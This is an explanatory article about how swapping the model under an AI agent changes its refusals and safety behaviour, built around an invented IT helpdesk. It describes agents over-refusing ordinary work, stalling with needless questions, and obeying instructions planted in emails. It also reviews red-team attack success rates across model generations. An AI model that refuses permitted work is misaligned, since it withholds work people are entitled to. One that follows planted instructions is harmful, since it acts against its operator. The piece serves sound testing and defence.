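# Refusal and safety behaviour of AI agents after a model upgrade

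## What a model upgrade can change in an agent that was already approved

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses its own steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools, such as an email account, a database or an expenses system. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and waits for the next question, an agent repeatedly plans, acts, looks at the result and adjusts. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an employee who gives an agent photographs of receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes them, picks out the amounts and files the claim. If the expenses system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may stop and ask whether to look up the company's policy before trying again.

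Two organisations are normally responsible for such an agent. The vendor, such as Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) or OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), trains the model and serves it over an API, the interface through which other people's software sends it requests. The operator runs the agent on a model that it did not train. It picks the model, writes the instructions, connects the tools and is responsible for the results. The harness is the software that feeds the model prompts, files and tool results and carries out its tool calls. To send an email, for example, the model produces a request and the harness carries it out.

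A model upgrade replaces an agent's model with a newer version and can leave everything else unchanged. In the operator's code, it may be a one-line change. Operators usually upgrade for better benchmark scores, speed or price. But people tested and approved the agent as a whole, with the old model, and after the upgrade it may refuse work it used to do or carry out requests it previously declined.

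In an invented example, whose numbers are also invented, a company runs an IT helpdesk agent with three jobs. It judges whether suspicious emails forwarded by employees are phishing, meaning messages that trick the reader into giving up a password or opening a malicious file. It resets forgotten passwords after an identity check, and it answers questions about computer trouble using the company's old support tickets. The company approved the agent on one model and must now decide whether to switch to a newer one from the same vendor. The helpdesk is a difficult case because the agent routinely handles attack emails and login details, so its legitimate work looks much like the work it is forbidden to do.

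### Four layers that can refuse

A refusal is any outcome in which the system declines a request, whether the model says so in words or a filter blocks it. It can come from the model's own training, the vendor's safety classifier, instructions that the harness inserts, or the operator's guardrails. Upgrading the model replaces the training and often changes the classifier. The text of the harness instructions and the code of the guardrails stay the same, but their effect can still change.

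An upgrade can change the model's training. Vendors train their models to decline some requests and help with others, and some publish what they are aiming for. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave, and the company revises it over time. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides the spec into hard rules, which no operator or user can override, and defaults, which are the model's "best guess" where nobody has stated a preference. The hard rules mostly prohibit things like helping with catastrophic or physical harm. The defaults cover much of the rest, and operators can change them by instruction.

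None of this guarantees what a given model will do. OpenAI writes that the Spec usually runs up to three months ahead of its current models, that training can never cover every situation, and that a model can learn the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in new situations. So a refusal that an operator expects may come from a firm rule, a default or an accident of training, and the three look alike from the outside. A new model has its own mix of the three, and it may also decline in a different way. Guangshuo Zang, in *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety*, points to the "safe completion" that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, in which the model gives the harmless part of what the user asked for instead of refusing outright. Software that looks for a clear yes or no will have trouble with such a response.

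The safety classifier is a separate filter that the vendor runs alongside the model, and it can block a request or a response whatever the model would have done. Anthropic distinguishes these blocks from the model's own refusals, though both reach the operator's software in much the same form. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists six Claude models that have safety classifiers, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The categories are cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to make the model print its internal reasoning, and a general category for everything else. Anthropic warns that benign work can trigger the cyber category, so that category matters most for a helpdesk that handles many phishing emails.

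Anthropic sets these safeguards separately for each model and category, based on what the model can do. A more capable model may therefore have a stricter filter than its predecessor, or one that its predecessor lacked. For example, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the classifiers that can cut off a response while the model is still writing it began with the Claude 4 models. An upgrade can also weaken filtering. Google's Gemini models let the operator set blocking thresholds for each kind of harm, and Zang notes that the defaults differ between models and that newer stable releases block nothing by default. An operator who never set the thresholds could lose a filter just by changing the model's name.

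Some filters stay in place after a model upgrade. According to Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, Google runs a check for images of child sexual abuse, separate from Anthropic's own filters, on all the Anthropic models it hosts. The check therefore still applies when a company moves from one hosted Claude model to the next.

The harness, a layer that people tend to forget, adds text that the user never sees, such as standing instructions, tool descriptions and reminders. A cautious reminder can make a model refuse a task it would otherwise do. When Claude Opus 4.7 came out, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, inserted a malware warning in many places where it served no purpose, according to the blogger thezvi in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*. Thezvi took this to be a bug in some deployments that Anthropic had since fixed. A Claude Code release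 note, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*, lists a fix for what may be a related bug, in which subagents (helpers that do part of the main agent's work) wrongly flagged file reads with a malware warning when they ran on a different model from the main agent.

A new model may interpret the same text differently. thezvi quotes users who found Opus 4.7 too literal, one of whom changed his mind about the model after reworking his instructions. These reports are anecdotal, but a new model could plausibly treat a sentence as an order when the old model treated it as background. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) argues more broadly that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve.

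Harnesses can also change when the model does not. Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 to its own changes to the product, including a lower default effort level for the model and a caching change that dropped the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation. An operator who updates the harness and the model on the same day will find it harder to tell which one caused a problem.

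The fourth layer is guardrails, which belong entirely to the operator. A guardrail is a check that the operator adds outside the model, on its inputs, outputs or tool calls. Zang's rule of thumb is that the model proposes actions and the operator's system approves and executes them. In practice, the operator lists the tools each user may trigger, tests every value the model passes to a tool, and requires human approval for risky actions. The helpdesk company has one such check, which stops the password tool from running until the identity service has cleared the person asking.

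A model upgrade leaves the guardrail's code unchanged but may change the traffic it receives. The new model may call tools more often, or word its replies in ways that a filter tuned to the old phrasing misses. The operator also cannot judge the agent's behaviour by its words alone. As Zang observes, a model can refuse to write malware and still carry out a malicious tool call hidden in a document it has just read. An agent has complied if the harness carries out the action, regardless of the accompanying text.

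### Whose instructions count

That hidden tool call raises the question of which instructions an agent should follow when several sources give it conflicting ones. Chatbots mostly avoid this question. The instruction hierarchy ranks the sources by authority, with the vendor first, then the operator, then the user. Text found in tool results or documents has no authority. OpenAI calls its version the Chain of Command and uses "developer" for the operator. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the levels in the 2025 edition, from highest to lowest, as platform, developer, user, guideline and untrusted text.

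Suppose a company has told its helpdesk agent never to reset a password without an identity check, and an employee who is late for a meeting asks it to skip the check just this once. The company's rule outranks the employee's request, so the agent should insist on the check but still help with everything else. If a reported email contains a line telling any AI system that reads it to mark the message as safe, nobody with authority over the agent wrote that line. The agent should treat it as fairly strong evidence that the email is unsafe.

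Indirect prompt injection is the planting of instructions in material that an agent reads. An agent's resistance to it depends partly on the model's training, so an upgrade can raise or lower that resistance. Zang reports that one customer's agent resisted 94 per cent of prompt-injection tests on GPT-4o but 71 per cent on its successor, GPT-4.1. He attributes the drop to the newer model following instructions more literally, including those in retrieved documents. The figures come from a single unnamed customer, and Zang works for Promptfoo, which makes software for this kind of testing. His explanation is still worth taking seriously, because operators usually want a model that follows instructions closely.

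A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat every instruction in a document as an attack. If an employee asks the helpdesk agent to walk her through the repair steps in an old ticket, the agent should do so because she asked. An agent that refuses has misapplied the instruction hierarchy.

### Two kinds of error

The helpdesk company keeps 500 test cases in three sets. The must-complete set holds 300 pieces of legitimate work, and the must-refuse set holds 120 requests that the agent has to decline. The other 80 are conflict cases, in which instructions from different sources clash. Of these, 50 are hostile, like the email that vouches for itself, and 30 are legitimate, like the repair steps. Every case in the first two sets can end in one of four ways:

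| | The agent complies | The agent declines |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate request** | Correct. It examines a forwarded email and reports that it is phishing. | Over-refusal. It will not examine the email because the email contains a malicious link. |
| **Forbidden request** | Missed refusal. It resets a colleague's password for someone who has no right to ask. | Correct refusal. It declines the reset and points to the proper procedure. |

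A model upgrade can change the filter, the training and how the agent interprets every instruction at once, and these changes need not all make the agent more cautious. An upgraded agent that refuses too much may therefore also let more harmful requests through. For a single filter with a single threshold, it is roughly true that refusing more means letting less through.

Suppose the old model wrongly declined 6 of the 300 must-complete tasks and wrongly carried out 3 of the 120 must-refuse requests, while the new one wrongly declines 15 and wrongly carries out 9. Over-refusal has risen from 2 to 5 per cent, and missed refusals from 2.5 to 7.5 per cent. But the old model declined 6 + 117 = 123 of the 420 requests in total, and the new one declines 15 + 111 = 126. The overall refusal rate rises only from 29 to 30 per cent, so anyone who watches only that rate will miss both changes.

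Nothing unusual is needed to produce such a result. A classifier that is overly sensitive to security work would explain the first error. SC Media relayed complaints of this kind about Opus 4.7, whose updated filter reportedly flagged ordinary software discussions and cybersecurity teaching material. A model that follows planted text more faithfully, like the one Zang describes, would explain the second. These were different products, so neither case shows both errors in one agent, but a single upgrade could cause both.

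Wrongful refusals are also more likely to be reported than wrongful approvals, because an employee whose legitimate request fails will usually complain, while someone who has just gained access to a colleague's account will not.

### Refusals that nobody wrote down

When the company approved the helpdesk agent, its testers asked the agent to reset a colleague's password. The agent declined, and they recorded a pass without noting why it declined. The password tool checks that the person asking has proved who they are but, by an oversight, doesn't check that the account belongs to them. The old model detected the mismatch each time and refused the request. A more compliant model passes the request along, the identity check succeeds, and the tool resets the password, even though the company's own code works exactly as it did at approval.

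Approvals easily acquire this kind of dependence because a test records the outcome and seldom the layer that produced it. Many refusals are never tested. If the old model always declined to draft a fake phishing email, even for staff training, the company may never have had to decide whether its content policy, its own written rules on what the agent may say, disclose or do, should allow it, because the vendor's default settled the matter. OpenAI defines a default as behaviour that applies where nobody has specified anything, so an operator who specified nothing relies on the vendor's judgement, which the vendor can change.

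An upgrade can also remove protection that came from the old model's weakness. An operator may have left the agent with broad access to files because the old model could not complete enough steps in a row to misuse it. Nobody listed this limit as a safeguard, and upgrades are meant to remove such limits.

Newer models seem better behaved on the whole, which may make the refusals an agent gets from its model more dependable, but this is weak evidence that the agent will follow its operator's own rules. OpenAI reports that its models' compliance with the Model Spec has improved broadly from one model to the next, though it concedes that judging older models against recent policies inflates the gain a little. The Spec covers what OpenAI wants from its models in general, while the helpdesk company decides whether one employee may reset another's password. Zang lists refusal behaviour and built-in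 content filters among the things that should never serve as a security boundary, because refusal behaviour does not carry over between models and the filters change between versions.

The password case is easy to fix. The company can make the tool check that the account belongs to the person asking, so that the refusal no longer depends on the model, and keep the request in the must-refuse set to confirm that the check works. The fake phishing email is harder because no simple check on a tool call will catch it, and somebody must first decide what the rule is. The company also needs to turn unwritten permissions into explicit rules. The old model read malicious emails all day without refusing, but until the company added that work to its must-complete set, no written rule required the next model to do the same.

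## Whether earlier test results and the vendor's documents can be relied on

When a new model comes out, the company that runs the helpdesk agent has the results of its approval tests on the old model and the vendor's published report on the new one. Rerunning all 500 cases and reading the replies takes time, so the company first has to decide which of the old results still apply to the new model.

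Some earlier test results clearly still hold. The identity check on the password tool is ordinary code, so a test in which it blocked an unverified caller remains good evidence until somebody changes that code. The 500 cases and the content policy also still apply, because examining a forwarded phishing email is legitimate work whichever model does it. The old model's answers are a doubtful guide to how the new one will behave. Several research teams have put the same questions to successive versions of a model and found that refusals mostly don't stay stable, although the evidence is messier than the headline figures suggest. If refusals were stable across a vendor's models, the company could re-test a small sample and assume the rest.

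### Four model families, one generation apart

The most direct comparison is in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), a study from Appen, which supplies data for training and testing AI. For the study, 26 professional red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) wrote 726 prompts seeking help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half were text only, and half combined text with an image. The researchers gave all 726 prompts to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Mistral's Pixtral 12B and Alibaba's Qwen VL Plus. Later they gave the same prompts to the models' successors, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni.

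People then rated every reply for harm on a five-point scale without knowing which model had written it, producing 82,256 ratings over the two rounds. When they rated a reply "not at all harmful", the lowest category, they also marked whether it was a flat refusal, meaning a generic reply that declines and offers nothing else. The attack success rates below are the study's own, and the other two columns are calculated from the rating counts in its appendices.

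| Older model → newer model | Attack success rate | Ratings of "moderately harmful" or worse | Flat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 15% → 13% | 63% → 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 6% → 8% | 13% → 1.4% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 53% → 43% | 2% → 0.8% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 31% → 27% | 31% → 40% |

The GPT and Claude successors refused far less often, and attacks on them succeeded more often, by 8 and 10 percentage points. Attacks on the Pixtral and Qwen successors succeeded less often, by 7 and 5 points. On these numbers, an operator who tested GPT-4o and assumed that GPT-5 would respond the same way would have greatly overestimated refusals and somewhat underestimated harm.

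The paper's results section and Appendix D give different attack success rates for the older models. For GPT-4o, the results section gives 6.7 per cent for attacks with images and 4.3 per cent for text alone, while the appendix gives 9 and 30 per cent. On the appendix's figures, text-only attacks were slightly less successful against GPT-5, at 26 per cent, than against GPT-4o. On the results section's figures, they were about six times as successful, and Qwen's improvement nearly disappears. The appendix is the better guide because it matches the changes that Ford and colleagues state and the raw counts of ratings for seven of the eight models. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, the counts give 11 per cent rather than 9. GPT and Claude come out worse overall on either set of figures.

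A second difficulty is what counted as a successful attack. The published success rates almost exactly match the share of ratings above "not at all harmful", so replies rated "mildly harmful" seem to have counted as successes. If only "moderately harmful" and worse count, GPT-5 did slightly better than GPT-4o. GPT's entire increase came from "mildly harmful" ratings, which grew from 4 to 14 per cent of the total, and raters disagreed most often about whether a reply belonged in that category.

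The raters also changed. Seventeen people rated the older models and twelve rated the newer ones. The statistical analysis of refusals includes 29 participants, so apparently nobody took part in both rounds. A slightly stricter second panel would produce more "mildly harmful" ratings even if the models had not changed. Strictness can't easily explain all the changes, because the second panel gave Pixtral and Qwen lower scores than the first panel had given their predecessors. But an 8-point rise in GPT's rate, made up of mild ratings from a different set of people, is not strong evidence that GPT-5 is less safe.

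The evidence on refusals is much stronger. The fall in refusals from 63 per cent to under 1 per cent is too large for a change of panel to explain, though it may partly reflect a change of style. Nearly three-quarters of the ratings for GPT-5 went to harmless replies that were not flat refusals, as one would expect from a model trained to give safe completions. Software that recognised refusals by their stock phrases would have reported a collapse in safety, even though the share of seriously harmful replies went down.

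An operator can't infer from a high refusal rate that a model is safe, or from a low one that it is unsafe. The paper attributes Claude's low harm scores to Claude refusing more often than any other model family in both rounds, but its own table of refusals contradicts this. GPT-4o and Qwen VL Plus refused far more often than Claude Sonnet 3.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever refused outright, yet it had the lowest attack success rate of the four newer models.

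### A generation that was worse than its neighbours

Fixed prompts show how two models handle the same requests, but they are a weaker test of how a model handles an attacker who adapts to it. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) tested four generations of Gemma, a family of Google models that anyone can download, with a program that searches for attacks automatically. The program started with 400 harmful requests in seven categories, varied them, kept the versions that worked best on the model under attack, and repeated this for 200 rounds. Mitra ran the search three times on each model from different random starting points and used another language model to judge the replies.

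| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply neither refused nor harmless (attack success) | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Reply was not a refusal | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| Attack success of the 400 original requests, without the search | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

An operator who upgraded from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, assuming that newer models are safer, would have got a model that was easier to attack. The next upgrade would have given them one that was harder to attack than Gemma 2. The same pattern appears with the plain requests, which were identical for every generation.

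Gemma 2's three runs ranged widely, from 9.7 to 30.6 per cent, but every run on Gemma 3 still gave a higher figure than every run on Gemma 2 and Gemma 4. Comparing two models with three runs each gives six results, which can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways. In 2 of those 20, every result in one group is higher than every result in the other, so chance alone would separate the models this completely 10 per cent of the time. No outcome of the experiment could have given a lower probability. Mitra therefore claims a consistent pattern but not statistical significance. The first version of the paper did claim significance, with probabilities of about 3 per cent, but the revised version of November 2026 attributes those probabilities to a fault in the code that ran the test.

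The revision also corrects how successful attacks are counted, which matters more to an operator. The first version counted any reply that was not a refusal as a success, while the new version also requires the judge to find harmful content in the reply. The old measure, kept in the second row of the table, gives rates two to three times higher because many replies engaged with the subject but contained nothing dangerous. For copyright, the first version reported 100 per cent success against every generation, and the corrected figures are between 16 and 34 per cent.

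The error grew to between 6 and 16 times when Mitra replayed attacks found on one model generation against another. The replayed attacks produced harmful replies in only 1.4 to 7.9 per cent of cases, so a low score on an old attack set is weak evidence of safety until someone updates the attacks.

Both measures rank the four generations in the same order, but attack success rates from different documents may not measure the same thing. Even the corrected rates may be too high. A larger model re-read 52 of the replies and agreed with only 34 of the first judge's 46 harmful verdicts.

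Some individual categories changed even more than the totals. The success rate in the cybercrime category rose from 47 per cent on Gemma 2 to 83 on Gemma 3, then fell to 2 on Gemma 4. The rate for misinformation rose from 17 to 80 and then fell only to 53, although it varied a lot between runs. So Gemma 4 would be a large improvement for the helpdesk company, which cares about attacks on computers, and a much smaller one for an operator whose agent writes articles for the public.

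The reason Gemma 3 did badly is unknown. The model was the first in its family to handle images, and Mitra suspects that the redesign disturbed its safety training. Each generation was also larger than the last, from 7 to 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and Google's training methods may have changed. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it covers only one family of models.

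### Scores that belong to one version

The concern that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same dates back to at least 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They compared two snapshots of GPT-3.5 and two of GPT-4, taken close together, and found large changes between them. Two snapshots of two commercial models are too few to show whether such changes are normal.

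In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the same thing in models that anyone can download. They tested three successive generations of each of four model families, Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, for a total of twelve checkpoints (specific released versions of a model). Each checkpoint answered 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, with each question worded in three different ways. The benchmarks covered truthfulness, social bias, toxic language and exaggerated refusal.

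On average, a score rose or fell by 8.00 percentage points from one generation to the next. Some movement would occur by chance with only 200 questions, so the researchers simulated the average change if the generations did not differ, which was 2.22 points. The observed change was 3.6 times as large, and it was still 7.68 points when they looked only at successors of the same size as their predecessors. Of the changes, 47.5 per cent were for the worse. Model families also moved in opposite directions. On the benchmark meant to catch exaggerated refusal, Qwen's score fell from 74 to 64 per cent over the three generations, while Gemma's rose from 64 to 77 per cent.

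Fan and colleagues conclude that a score applies only to the checkpoint that was tested. They say anyone who quotes a score should give the exact version and test date, and should test again after each materially new release. They count a release as materially new if it changes the model's weights, size, instruction training, tokenizer or chat template. A re-release with identical weights doesn't count.

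This rule is sensible, but the study supports it less directly than it might seem. Four of the five benchmarks were modified versions. The refusal benchmark asked models for yes-or-no answers and marked the answers against labels assigned by a rule, so it is weak evidence of what the models would have done with a real request. All the models were small, with 12 billion parameters or fewer, and the researchers ran them in a compressed form. They say the results should not be extended to larger models or to models served over a vendor's API, which most operators use.

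An operator using a vendor's API also can't see the weights, so it can't apply the materiality test itself. It can instead treat every new model name or dated version as a new checkpoint, and avoid any model name that the vendor can switch to a newer model without notice.

### The evidence for stability

There is a reasonable case for relying on earlier test results. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 downloadable models on four benchmarks, using more than 7 million replies. It measured over-refusal and harmful compliance separately and concluded that both stay fairly stable across generations of a model family. One snapshot is therefore "reasonably representative" of its family's safety profile, at least for the generations tested. If that were generally true, an operator who stayed with the same vendor would need only a light re-test.

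There is little statistical evidence that safety behaviour is stable within a model family. Al Hasan and Biswas compared the spread of scores within the Llama and Qwen families with the spread between them, and the difference between the families was not statistically significant for over-refusal (p = 0.07) or harmful compliance (p = 0.14). They reasonably attribute this to the small number of generations in each family, but a test too small to detect much either way is poor evidence of stability.

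Their detailed results also vary more than their summary suggests. As an example of consistency, they cite Llama's over-refusal on a hate-speech benchmark, which was 6.6 per cent in Llama 2 and 8.6 per cent in Llama 3.1, but it was 17.1 per cent in Llama 3, which came between them. On another benchmark, made of harmless prompts that look risky, refusals fell by two-thirds, from 11.1 per cent in Llama 3 to 3.7 per cent in its point release, Llama 3.1.

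Still, every Llama model of 7 or 8 billion parameters refused harmless prompts more often than every Qwen model of 7 billion, on all four benchmarks. This difference between families helps an operator choose between vendors. It doesn't help the helpdesk company much in predicting whether an agent that wrongly declined 2 per cent of legitimate tasks last month will decline 2 per cent or 5 per cent next month, because models from the same family could produce either figure.

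Refusal rates can change greatly between model versions, even on legitimate work that resembles the helpdesk's. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports how 16 models handled labelling tasks such as rating how offensive a text was, which, like judging a phishing email, requires reading unpleasant material. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 refused 87 per cent of the offensiveness tasks, Llama 3 refused 23 per cent and Llama 3.1 refused 6 per cent. Refusals rose in Google's Gemma, from 0.2 per cent in the first-generation 7-billion-parameter model to 13 per cent in the second-generation 9-billion-parameter model. The researchers counted refusals by their opening phrases, which misses subtler ones, but differences this large should remain even if those were counted.

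The prompts in the Gemma 2 test told the model to answer as a person of a particular race, religion, gender or disability. When the researchers left that sentence out, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model refused almost none of the offensiveness tasks. The refusal problem therefore appeared only when the prompt included that instruction. Operators who test a new model without their own standing instructions could miss this kind of problem.

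### What the old results are still good for

None of these studies tested an agent with tools, and they disagree on how much behaviour changes. Together, they are still enough to show that the helpdesk company should first rerun all three test sets on the new model, with the company's own instructions and tools in place, and not count any of the old model's refusals or completions as evidence about the new one.

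The old results are the baseline for the new model. A finding that the new model wrongly declines 15 of 300 legitimate tasks means little until the company knows that the old one declined 6. The same judge has to mark both models' replies for the comparison to be valid. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models mark everything, and the two agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal but poorly on harmful compliance. One judge put Llama 3.1's rate of harmful compliance on the hate-speech benchmark at 0.11 per cent, and the other put it at 1.12 per cent. A company that updates its grader along with its model could therefore mistake a difference between graders for a change in the model's behaviour.

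To mark earlier tests again, testers need the old model's full replies as well as the pass marks. Fan and colleagues stored only totals for each test, so they could not see which answers had changed between generations. They have since altered their software to keep everything.

### Reading a system card

A system card, the vendor's published report on a model's capabilities and safety tests, looks like a way round some of this work. It compares the new model with the old one, on far more prompts than most operators could write, and it comes out with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 appeared on 28 May, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Claude Opus 5, on 24 July. The card for Opus 5 gives these figures for the two models:

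| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless response rate, API, no system prompt | 97.46% | 96.34% |
| Harmless response rate, claude.ai | 98.79% | 98.54% |
| Over-refusal rate, API, no system prompt | 0.35% | 0.09% |
| Over-refusal rate, claude.ai | 0.55% | 0.47% |

The harmless response rate is the share of clearly harmful prompts that the model responded to without helping with the harm. Flat refusals count, as do replies that steer the person somewhere safe. The over-refusal rate is the share of benign prompts on sensitive subjects that the model declined to engage with. Anthropic wrote both sets of prompts, which cover the same 16 areas of its usage policy in seven languages. The system prompt is the text that an operator places before every conversation. Anthropic's consumer product, claude.ai, has its own system prompt.

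Rates close to 100 per cent are easier to judge when expressed as failure rates. On the API, Opus 4.8 gave a harmful reply to 2.54 per cent of the harmful prompts and Opus 5 to 3.66 per cent, a relative increase of 44 per cent. Opus 5 also wrongly refused only about a quarter as many benign prompts. A more permissive model would produce this pattern, so an operator might conclude that its must-refuse set deserves the most attention.

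That conclusion would be premature for the helpdesk. Anthropic explains that the extra failures came mainly from questions about illegal drugs and disordered eating, where Opus 5 sometimes gave more practical detail than it should have. Users rarely ask an IT helpdesk about these topics. An average over 16 policy areas could just as easily hide a real deterioration in one of them, so the explanation under such a table is often more useful than the table itself.

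Anthropic measured these rates without the additional safeguards that it applies in production, so they describe only the model's own behaviour and exclude anything a safety classifier might block. The separate chapter on cybersecurity covers the classifiers and is less reassuring for security-minded operators. Anthropic reports there that Opus 5's classifiers catch nearly as much harmful cyber activity as those of Claude Fable 5, a more capable and more tightly guarded model, and far more than those of earlier Opus models. So the model has become less likely to refuse while the filter around it has become broader, and the table above covers only the first of these changes.

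Anthropic also loosened parts of the filter. Opus 5's classifiers allow a search for weaknesses in source code but block the same search in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to be looking at. They also interrupt defensive work such as patching and incident response much less often than Fable 5's do. Anthropic expects users to find Opus 5 similar to earlier Opus models in this respect, based on a sample of security-related sessions with Opus 4.7 and 4.8 that a language model had sorted into defensive and other work. An IT helpdesk that reads hundreds of malicious emails may or may not count as incident response. The card doesn't settle this, but it can be tested through the live API.

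Even with the filter left out, a vendor's refusal rates do not carry over to one operator's work. If the helpdesk's must-complete tasks were like Anthropic's benign prompts, an over-refusal rate of 0.09 per cent would produce less than one wrong refusal in 300 tasks. In the invented example, the new model refused 15. Both results could be correct because Anthropic's prompts are single questions, while the helpdesk's tasks involve hostile emails, login details, tools and several steps.

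The system prompt also affects test results. With the claude.ai system prompt, Opus 5's harmless response rate rose by 2.2 points and its over-refusal rate rose from 0.09 to 0.47 per cent. A small part of these changes may arise because the model always reasons before answering on claude.ai, while the API figures mix runs with and without reasoning. Both changes are larger than the differences between the two models on the API. An operator's system prompt will differ from claude.ai's, and only the operator can measure its effect.

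Comparisons between models are also more reliable within one system card, because Anthropic updates its tests from release to release and re-scores the older models each time. The figures for Opus 4.8 in the Opus 5 card may therefore differ from those in Opus 4.8's own card. Anthropic tested the strength of Opus 5's cyber safeguards on an earlier snapshot of the model, and expects the results to hold for the final one.

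Comparing vendors is even harder, because each writes its own prompts and chooses its own judge. For example, OpenAI's figures for compliance with its Model Spec measure its models against OpenAI's own policies, so they are not comparable with Anthropic's rates.

The most useful parts of a card are often those where the vendor's reviewers describe in words what changed. The reviewers of Opus 5 found that its refusals were fuller than its predecessor's and more often explained what was wrong with the request, but that it was too ready to accept a harmful request presented as fiction or as a mock-up. The helpdesk company already has a case of that kind, the fake phishing email for staff training, and now has a reason to try several versions of it. In the earlier card, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust to prompt injection than Opus 4.7 in several agent settings before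 its safeguards were applied. An operator who reads this should go straight to its conflict set.

These admissions are somewhat reassuring about the cards' honesty, given that Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. The larger problem for an operator is that even an honest card reports results on prompts other than the operator's own. Operators can use a card to decide what to test first and to add cases to their test sets, but it doesn't justify dropping any.

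### Reading a migration guide

A migration guide is the vendor's instructions for moving software from one model to its successor. It lists renamed settings and features that no longer work, and gives advice on prompts. Most of it is about keeping the code running, so changes that affect refusals tend to appear under other headings.

Changed defaults, such as those for Google's blocking thresholds, are the easiest to overlook. Testers can avoid this by listing every setting the agent relies on and setting each one explicitly before testing starts. Otherwise the tests will measure the combined effect of the new model and the new defaults.

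An upgrade can also introduce new ways for a response to end. If a harness isn't built to handle Anthropic's classifiers cutting off a reply midway, it may treat the partial reply as complete, crash, or retry indefinitely. In all three cases, the agent looks unreliable to the employee waiting for an answer, and it may not occur to anyone that the cause was a refusal.

Operators should read the vendor's prompting advice most closely. If the vendor says the new model follows instructions more literally, the operator should test whether it also follows planted instructions more readily, as seems to have happened to Zang's customer on GPT-4.1. The operator should also test before following advice to delete old instructions that the new model no longer needs, since one of them may be what stops the agent from doing something the company forbids.

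A vendor's migration guide can't warn an operator about dependencies the vendor doesn't know of, such as the helpdesk company's password tool relying on the old model to notice a mismatched account. Changes to the harness have their own release notes, which is where the fix for Claude Code's misplaced malware warnings appeared. Documents about intended behaviour also call for caution, because a new rule in OpenAI's Model Spec may not yet describe how the model on sale behaves.

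The table below lists what to look for in a vendor's documents and what each item should lead the operator to test.

| What the documents mention | What to test |
|---|---|
| A changed rate or a noted weakness in a policy area close to the agent's work | Must-complete and must-refuse cases in that area, with extra cases added |
| A new, stricter or looser safety classifier | The whole must-complete set through the live API, and must-refuse cases in the filter's categories |
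| Refusals that are longer, partial or differently worded | Whether the harness and the grader still recognise a refusal |
| Greater readiness to accept fiction, mock-ups or other innocent-sounding reasons | Must-refuse cases that come with a plausible excuse |
| Changed resistance to prompt injection, or more literal instruction-following | The whole conflict set, both hostile and legitimate cases |
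| Changed default settings | All three sets, after fixing every setting explicitly |
| Better performance on long tasks or with tools | Guardrails and tool permissions that the old model never put under strain |

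## Recognising a refusal and finding what caused it

When the helpdesk company reruns the three test sets on the new model, it gets 500 results and has to decide which are refusals. With a chatbot, reading the reply is usually enough. But an agent can also refuse by skipping a step, which may look like an answer to an employee, and a filter can stop the agent before it writes anything, which may look like a crash.

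### How an agent declines

The most familiar form of refusal is a plain statement that the agent won't do the task. Test software often detects these by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't", but this method has become unreliable. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and classified the replies. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90 per cent of their refusals. By early 2026, the figure was between 0 and 4 per cent. A search for apologies that worked well on a 2024 model would miss nearly every refusal by a current one, so refusals would seem to have almost disappeared after the upgrade.

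In about one in ten of the study's refusals, the agent never directly said no, and in a few it blamed a missing ability. An agent that says it cannot open a file may be refusing, or its file tool may be broken. Searching for refusal phrases also produces false positives in a helpdesk, because phishing emails often contain lines like "we were unable to process your payment" and a good report on one quotes them.

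A partial answer gives some of what the user asked for and leaves out the rest. An agent asked whether an email is phishing might explain how to spot phishing in general but never give a verdict. Li and colleagues classed 4 per cent of all replies as partial, and found that 39 per cent of outright refusals came with a useful substitute, such as safer information on the same subject. Testers can catch these replies by writing down in advance what a finished job contains. For the phishing task, that is a verdict on that email and the reasons for it.

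A needless clarifying question is harder to judge, because asking is often right. It amounts to a refusal when the request already contained the answer, or when the agent runs overnight and nobody is there to reply. Phrase searches miss it, and a model judge that sees only the last message may take it for diligence. The simplest test is to reply with a scripted "yes, go ahead". If the agent then does the work, it has only wasted some time, but if it asks another question, it has in effect declined.

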